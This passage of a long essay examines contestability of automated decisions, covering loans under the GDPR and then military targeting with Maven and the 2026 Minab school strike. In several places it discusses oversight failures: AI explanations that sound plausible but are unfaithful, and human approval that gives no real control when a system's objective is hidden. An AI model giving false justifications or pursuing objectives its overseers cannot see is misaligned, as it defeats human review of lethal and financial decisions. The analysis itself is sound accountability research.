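where m is its model's estimate and f is what it has on file. The decision can go wrong because the model is bad, because the file is wrong, or because the bank never asked about something that matters.

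Explanations show how the model responds to changes in its inputs, which proves surprisingly little about whether a particular decision was wrong. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the applicant would have got the loan with £10 more a month, and everyone agrees that £10 can't matter that much. The bank must then be wrong about one of two nearly identical people, but its mistake may be that it would have approved the imaginary one. Or suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances. That is odd, but even if LIME's surrogate model fits well, it proves only that the bank's model gives inaccurate estimates somewhere near her case. Freiesleben and colleagues prove such limits for three kinds of explanation, assuming in each proof that the human intuition is correct. Since most models are wrong somewhere, the bank could admit that its model has errors and still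 keep its decision.

They would give the applicant other evidence. To begin with, she should learn whether equally good models disagree about her. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random starting weights. The bank could repeat the training with other choices and report what share a of the resulting models would have approved her. The chance that a model picked at random from this group decides wrongly is then at least

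min(a, 1 − a)

because whichever decision is right, all the models on the other side are wrong. If 35 of 100 models would have approved her, the chance is at least 35 per cent.

This theorem concerns a model that the bank has not yet picked, but the applicant already knows that the chosen model refused her. If refusal was the right decision, all 65 models that refused her were right. The disagreement among the models shows that the bank's method is unreliable for her, which is a good reason for a human to look at the case, but it doesn't mean that this refusal has a 35 per cent chance of being mistaken.

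She should also be able to see her file and run the model on corrected values. If the late payment belongs to another customer with the same name, and the model would approve her without it, the bank can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model. The corrected result is the strongest kind of evidence on the list, and an explanation of the original score would not have provided it.

Finally, a loan applicant should be able to submit facts that the model never considers. A professor who accuses a student of cheating can take the student's drafts and version history into account, but a model with a fixed list of features can't use evidence outside that list. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, on average, the best possible decisions with more information are wrong no more often than the best possible decisions with less. But a bank doesn't have an ideal model for every document,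 so the applicant has to persuade a person that hers matters. She will also send only documents that help her, which the proof doesn't account for.

They argue that the GDPR already entitles people to all this. The reading is convincing for new facts, since Article 22 lets people give their point of view, and for errors in the file, since people can see their data and have it corrected. It is much less convincing for the disagreement between models, because the judges in *Dun & Bradstreet* required an account of the procedure the company actually applied, and these would be models it never used.

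### How far counterfactuals support a challenge

Huang and Grote (2026) use a lower standard in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, asking whether information shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it wouldn't win the case. By that standard, a counterfactual can be powerful evidence of discrimination. A job applicant who learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white needs little else to justify a review.

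But he may not receive that counterfactual. It may be equally true that he would have got the interview with one more internship, and a company that wants to avoid a dispute can tell him only that. Checking each protected characteristic separately can also miss discrimination. A model that rejects a black woman might also reject her as a white woman or a black man, but interview her as a white man. With n characteristics that each have two values, there are 2^n − 1 combinations of changes to test, or 31 for five characteristics. Many models don't take race as an input, so the test can't change it, although they may partly infer it from a postcode.

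Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find wrong data. In another example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual reveals the error only if it happens to mention that ratio and she knows the right one, whereas asking her to check her file would reveal it every time.

Huang and Grote propose letting people question the model by choosing which facts to change. They accept a limit on the number of questions, because otherwise someone could reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. Since a layperson may not know what to ask, they also want case workers to help, as Vredenburgh proposed. This would be expensive, and they leave open how much cost is reasonable.

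### Justification instead of explanation

Górski doubts that customers need to know how the model works. Like Zerilli and colleagues, he compares the model to a judge, who has to justify a ruling but not describe her brain activity. He takes a justification to consist of the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them. He argues that a bank should not justify a decision just by citing a score, much as a Polish judge who relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert decided the case. In his research, lawyers found the output of explanation tools alien to the way they work. A bank that passes such output to its customers complies only on paper, which he calls "regulatory fiction".

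Górski is right that a bank owes its customer a justification and that a list of weights isn't one. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, which he doesn't discuss, the court rejected bare formulas for much the same reason. But a justification written afterwards may have nothing to do with why the model refused the customer. Górski suggests that language models, supported by a layer of expert rules, could write these justifications. Without a check on faithfulness, that would resemble the Frogger program, which produced a plausible human reason for any move. An appeal court can check a judge's stated reasons, but most refused customers never go to court, so they need to know that the reason they are given is true. American law requires the stated reason to be true, though it doesn't require the argument that Górski wants.

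### What explanation still contributes

None of these critics shows that applicants could do without explanations. Freiesleben and colleagues let the applicant run the model on corrected data, which gives her a counterfactual explanation in which she chooses the change. She can also use the main reasons for the refusal to decide which entries in a long file to check first.

Their proofs also deal only with whether the bank misjudged her by its own standards. They deliberately set aside decisions that are wrong because of the reason behind them. If a bank refused someone because of her race, she doesn't have to prove that she would have repaid, because the refusal was wrong either way. Exposing that reason takes a faithful explanation or a test that can also reveal it. Huang and Grote add that the usual alternatives, such as having independent bodies certify models, give the individual no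 part in the process. Certification may well prevent more bad decisions than individual complaints do, but it doesn't help a person whom a good model has misjudged.

### When the firm that must explain lacks the evidence

A right to an explanation is of little use if the firm that must provide it doesn't know how the decision was made. *SCHUFA* closed one such gap by making the scoring agency answerable. The Consumer Credit Directive, however, requires the lender to explain, and the lender may have received only a score. Górski notes that when several companies build and run a system together, each may know little about the others' part. Article 86 has the same weakness in recruitment, because the employer has to explain the decision but the software's maker knows how the system works. The maker's duty to supply instructions for interpreting the output is among those postponed to December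 2027.

The records needed to challenge a decision may also be deleted. American lenders have to keep an application and the information they used for 25 months, long enough for most disputes. The GDPR prohibits firms from keeping personal data longer than they need it, which protects privacy but can lead them to delete evidence needed for a later challenge. The AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. The Uber drivers' case lasted longer than either minimum, from their complaint in 2020 to a decision in 2026.

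An applicant's right of access covers only her own data. She can't see the files of people the bank approved, so she can hardly show that the bank treated similar applicants better. Only a regulator, a court or a researcher with the bank's cooperation can make that comparison.

### Feeds, assistants and cars

These rights don't cover most of the automated choices people encounter, because the choices are too small or too indirect. A feed that shows one video instead of another, or an assistant that recommends one bank over another, rarely has legal or similarly serious effects on the user. The rights also don't cover a car braking for a shadow, because the car isn't deciding on an application.

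Other laws require partial explanations. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must state in their terms the main criteria they use to recommend content, and the largest must offer a feed that doesn't use a profile of the user. These criteria describe the system in general, much like the explanation Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi found in the GDPR. A platform that removes someone's post, makes it harder to find or closes an account must give that person specific reasons and state whether it used automated means. It also can't leave complaints entirely to software. For assistants, the AI Act mainly requires that people know they are dealing with a machine. Neither law entitles a user to know why a chatbot gave a particular answer.

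With cars, the law relies on records and liability. New cars in the EU must carry a recorder that saves data such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash, and American regulators require companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. These records show what the car did but not why its network did it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, partly makes up for this. It treats software as a product and lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the technology is so complex that an injured person with a credible case can't reasonably prove one. Someone injured by a self-driving car may therefore win without anyone explaining the network. But the directive covers only injuries, damaged property and lost data, so people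 can't use it if all they lost was a loan or a job.

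## Military targeting and autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes, and people targeted in a strike cannot appeal the decision. The people who might use an explanation are the lawyer who reviews a weapon before the armed forces adopt it, the officer who approves a strike, and the investigator who examines the strike afterwards. Some of the AI they deal with only helps people choose targets. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention.

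### From data to strike

The Pentagon's main program for choosing targets is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the system takes a user from raw data to an attack.

The software combines satellite images, drone video, radar signals and documents on one map. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, recalled that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Explaining a model adds little at this stage. Analysts need to know where each item came from and how old it is, and the software can show them that only if someone recorded it.

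Image-recognition networks then search the pictures and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A language model, so far Anthropic's Claude, can look for patterns across thousands of these detections. Analysts confirm or reject the labels, and a heat map could help them by showing which part of a picture led the network to label a lorry as a missile launcher. According to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. Maven has probably improved since.

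Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Many others are "deliberate" targets, such as naval bases, which analysts select long before a war. Central Command keeps a list of these that goes back decades, military lawyers examine it, and reviewers check each target again in the last day or two before a strike. An officer who asks why such a building is a target would find the answer in a database entry.

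Maven proposes aircraft or other weapons for an attack and compares them by time, distance and fuel. The user picks one and orders the strike in the same program. Reading an explanation at this point would delay the strike. On the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran in February 2026, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, or one every minute and a half on average, though planners had chosen many of them in advance. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS believes that Maven speeds up decisions without making them less careful, but it gives no figures for mistakes, and the larger team might have caught some that 20 people would miss.

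An officer also has to judge things that no model of the target covers. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that in British operations, a legal adviser considers whether the forces could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether they should. An army that lawfully strikes an enemy commander may still lose the help of the people living nearby. A list of the features that made a building look military doesn't help an officer judge that risk.

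After a strike, analysts assess the damage in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit the intended target and what it did. In the third, they review all the relevant images and intelligence to work out what happened. An explanation of a model's recommendation could be useful evidence at this stage, when analysts are not rushed, provided that the military has kept the model and the data as they were on the day of the strike.

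### Legal review before use

The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. Under the review test described in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018), a weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can aim it at a lawful target, if its effects are uncontrollable, or if it causes unnecessary suffering. Most autonomous weapons would pass this test, so the dispute is about how armies use them. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions.

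Salmanowitz argues that explanations could let testers see, in simulated missions, which cues a weapon relied on and how it dealt with unfamiliar ones. Reviewers could then debate whether it was accurate enough instead of guessing how it might behave. Developers could also program a weapon to fire only if its explanation met certain criteria. If operators used explanations to decide which tasks to hand over to a weapon, as DARPA's programme intended, responsibility for a later mistake could be traced to whoever made that decision.

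Her case is strongest for testing. If a network recognises tanks by the churned mud around them, an engineer with a heat map and enough time has a good chance of finding out, just as LIME revealed that a classifier was identifying wolves by the snow behind them. Letting a weapon fire based on its own explanation is much riskier. The bird system described colours that were not in the photograph because they were typical of the species, and a weapon could likewise produce an acceptable but false reason for an unlawful attack, which would also mislead the investigators.

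Holding the person who delegated the task responsible is fair only if that person could have foreseen the failure from the explanations. The players in the Oregon State experiment missed most of the faults even with a careful review procedure. An officer might read every explanation, approve the weapon, and take the blame for a fault that hardly anyone would have found.

### Kovite's comparison with soldiers

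In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019) doubts an assumption that critics of military AI often make, that a soldier, unlike a machine, can explain why he fired. Kovite, a legal adviser at the American Red Cross and a reserve Army lawyer, draws on the same kind of psychology as Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study. In one experiment, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked to name a detergent. They explained their choice by saying that they liked the box or that their mothers used it.

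Kovite thinks people die in war because soldiers' assumptions blind them to civilians. In 2011, American soldiers in Afghanistan called in an air attack on what they took to be men with a weapon building a fighting position. They were girls cutting grass with sickles. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers in that area every day for a week, which probably led them to see a threat where there was none. In 2015, an American gunship crew over the Afghan city of Kunduz asked whether the people outside a building might be civilians. The soldier directing them replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. The building was a Doctors Without Borders hospital, and the attack killed about 40 people. Kovite argues that a well-designed program would be less likely to reason this way, and that people could correct it more easily if it explained its reasoning.

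Kovite is right that soldiers' explanations are a low standard, but she compares real soldiers with a program that DARPA still hoped to build. Language models have since shown the same weakness in their explanations. The Kunduz case also supports her less than she thinks. The crew asked the right question, and a program that reassessed the target from the same mistaken belief about the building could have given the same answer.

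Soldiers can also face consequences. Central Command published a long, redacted report on Kunduz within seven months and disciplined 16 people, though nobody faced criminal charges. The report and the discipline were possible because investigators could question the people involved and compare their accounts with recordings and messages, even if none of those people fully understood their own minds.

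### Wood's case against relying on explanations

Wood agrees that explanations help engineers design weapons and find faults, but thinks they do little for the people who use weapons in combat. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI at all. Some missiles home in on radar signals, and some ships' guns shoot at anything that approaches with a certain speed and heading. Users of such a weapon need to know when it works and when it doesn't, but not why it picks a target.

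Some future weapons will be opaque. If one operates without supervision, nobody will be there to read its explanations during the mission. Reading them beforehand doesn't solve the problem, because the weapon's choices will depend on details such as light, temperature and angle of approach. Any list of the possibilities short enough to use would leave out cases that matter.

If a human supervises the weapon, a short explanation may omit the factor that is about to cause a mistake, while a full one takes too long to read and may require a computer scientist's training. Wood also worries that commanders will treat explanations as a substitute for training and assume that anyone who has worked with one explainable system can operate another.

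Wood would rather have people learn a system's habits by working with it, as a soldier does with a combat dog. The handler can't read the dog's mind but knows when it is likely to misbehave, so he thinks it reasonable to hold the handler responsible for mistakes. Wood says he can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, but that a written guide would not help a stranger much, because "faster and more frantic" means little to someone who has never seen Buddy sniff normally.

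The experiments on overreliance support much of this, especially the worry about hurried readers. The comparison with dogs works well for a drone with a dedicated handler, but less well for Maven, which had roughly 80,000 users by CSIS's estimate and combines many models and data sources that can change without the users noticing. A handler also learns a dog's habits by seeing its mistakes, whereas an officer who approves a strike may never find out that it hit the wrong building.

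Wood may be too generous in assuming that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to favor missing a real target over hitting a false one. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American official, said that the military uses targeting systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

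In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. He argues that an army may fight only if someone can be responsible for such deaths, because respecting the value of the victims' lives requires at least that. He then considers who could be responsible.

The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft would sometimes attack the wrong people, and they could not predict what it would learn. The officer who sent it did not choose the target, and the more freely the machine chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer. The machine can't be punished, because it can't suffer. Since nobody is left to hold responsible, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong. He compares them to child soldiers, whom an army can neither fully control nor fairly blame.

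Like Matthias's argument about learning machines, this one is easiest to challenge where it excuses the person who chose to use the machine. An officer who releases a weapon that may attack surrendering soldiers can be held responsible for taking that risk, whatever the weapon then does. American military lawyers take a similar view. Salmanowitz quotes the Pentagon's law of war manual, under which the law "imposes obligations on persons" and not on weapons.

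Sparrow could reply that this makes guilt a matter of luck. Suppose two officers deploy identical weapons after identical tests, and only one weapon commits a massacre. It seems unfair to call only one officer a war criminal. But both made the same decision and can answer for it. If the tests showed that the weapon often ignored white flags, both were reckless. If it had passed every reasonable test, the massacre is closer to an accident, like a shell hitting a house because of a hidden defect, and the state can still compensate the families.

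Sparrow's remaining argument is that an act that looks exactly like a war crime might have no criminal behind it, since the law usually requires intent. Whether that makes the weapon wrong to use depends on what people owe the dead. Sparrow is right if they owe the dead a culprit, but armies could in principle meet an obligation to provide an honest account, compensation, and punishment for anyone who took an unreasonable risk. Explanations from the testing stage would be useful evidence for this, because they could show what the officers had reason to know.

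### Whether human approval is enough

Armed forces usually respond to such worries by keeping a human in the loop, which means a person must approve each attack. The neuroscientist Uri Maoz argued in 2026 that this safeguard is an illusion if nobody knows the system's intentions. In an invented example, a program recommends bombing a bridge at eight in the morning. An officer approves because she knows enemy convoys use the bridge and wants to cut their supply route. But the program chose that time because it rates strikes by the number of vehicles destroyed, and the bridge is busiest then, mostly with commuters.

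A faithful explanation would help her a great deal. A plausible but unfaithful one, about convoys, would make things worse by confirming what she already believed. Still, "illusion" is too strong, because she could have asked who uses the bridge at eight and rejected the plan without knowing anything about the program's aims. The problem is also much smaller for a network that only labels objects, because an analyst can compare the label with the picture.

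Having enough time to review an AI system's output may matter more than knowing the system's intentions. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not guarantee control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told Albergotti that the military risks relying too much on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review".

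### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, including 168 children.

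The evidence of American responsibility is strong. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the military's own preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. The newspaper had also verified a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the naval base next to the school, and no other country in the war used Tomahawks. The school building once belonged to the base. Satellite images show that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers were removed, a sports field and three public entrances were added, and the walls were painted blue and pink.

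Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect their own agencies. They broadly agree that the target data was out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied data that still labelled the school as a military target, and officers at Central Command used that data to set the coordinates. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry.

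The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that, according to CNN's sources, the software for preparing targets also repeatedly showed officers alerts that intelligence was old and needed checking. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency" because they were in a hurry to provide targets. If this is true, the commanders ignored a simple and correct warning, and they did not need a better explanation of a model.

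Accounts conflict on AI's part in the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list. In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly named reliance on Maven as one cause, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. The headline mentions only AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target.

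Both versions could be true. Maven may have recommended a site that people had wrongly listed years earlier, and officers may have checked it less carefully because the recommendation came from software. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

The companies have said little that would settle the matter. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). His answer shows that a supplier may learn so little about how its model is used on a classified network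 that it can hardly explain what the model did.

The Pentagon has released almost nothing. An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a first version of the investigation in April. Central Command kept it and let only a handful of officers see what the people involved had said in interviews. Cohen's sources said nobody ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, an omission they called unprecedented for such a strike. Another official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace that stage. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and in July he said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." By 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

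### Which questions need records

Suppose that Maven did recommend the school and gave a perfectly faithful explanation. It might have listed the building's entry as a naval facility, its position beside a base, and the weapons within range. That would have accurately described the model's reasoning, even though the building was a school. The refused loan applicant had the same problem when her file contained another customer's late payment. The Decoder cites a report that the images of the site were seven years old. If so, the officer would have learned more from seeing the date of the images than from a heat map laid over them.

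Congress has been asking for a fuller account. More than 120 Democratic members wrote to the defence secretary in March about the use of AI in the strikes, and some two dozen senators later demanded the investigation's findings. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, propose that lawmakers question officials about how the military uses AI for targeting and how it protects civilians. For Minab, most of the open questions call for documents:

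| Question | What an explanation of the model could add | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the target list still show a naval facility? | Nothing | The history of the database entry and the 2019 note |
| Did Maven recommend the school, and why? | The reasons for the recommendation, if the explanation is faithful | Logs from that day, with the model and data it used |
| Did Claude play any part? | Nothing, unless someone finds its output | Stored prompts and answers |
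| Who saw the warnings and went ahead? | Nothing | A log of each alert and each response |
| Did anyone check the target, and how long did they have? | Nothing | Requests for new images and dated approvals |
| Who decided that speed mattered more than checking? | Nothing | Orders, messages and interviews |

The log of warnings may matter most in law, because attackers must take feasible precautions. An officer who honestly relied on a bad database is in a very different legal position from one who dismissed an alert about it. Such logs may well exist, since the officials who spoke to CNN knew about the alerts.

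Minab is therefore a poor example of the gap Sparrow feared. The missile didn't choose its target, and every step the press has described involved people with ranks and duties. In Bovens's terms, there are plenty of actors who could answer and a forum, Congress, that wants to question them, but the military has not given Congress what it needs to judge. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, allow an independent audit or account publicly after a strike gravely harms civilians. Such a rule would probably help the families in Minab more than any method for explaining models.

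The number of strikes makes this urgent. The United States hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. If one in a thousand of those targets were wrong, that would be more than 13 mistaken strikes.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help, because the school appeared in Iranian business listings and a program that compared targets with public records might have found it. An analyst could check such a finding in minutes without understanding the program, much as the people in the maze experiment could check a route. But if officers dismiss these alerts as well, the new software will change little. There is also little evidence so far that AI has made American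 strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found none, though a study of one small campaign can't show what newer systems do.

### Pentagon rules and the UN talks

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in January 2023. The directive says commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials have to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive these reviews in an emergency. The reviews would not apply to a program that only recommends targets to a person.

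The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, also cover programs like Maven. They say AI should be "traceable", meaning that the relevant staff should understand the technology well enough and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. If the military had applied this principle strictly to the whole targeting process, an audit might have found that the 2019 note was not linked to the target database. But the principle doesn't clearly require a record of each recommendation and approval, and it gives outsiders no right to see one.

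In 2026 the Pentagon demanded a contract that would allow "any lawful use" of Claude, while Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, and the company is challenging that label in court. In March the deputy defence secretary made Maven a permanent programme and put it under the Chief Digital and AI Office. That office already has DARPA's toolkit for making heat maps, so it has at least some means of testing Maven's image networks.

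International rules are further off. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text. The governments didn't decide whether it will be legally binding. Russia has resisted a binding text, and the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. If the text covers only weapons that select their own targets, it won't apply to strikes like the one on Minab, where officers set the coordinates.
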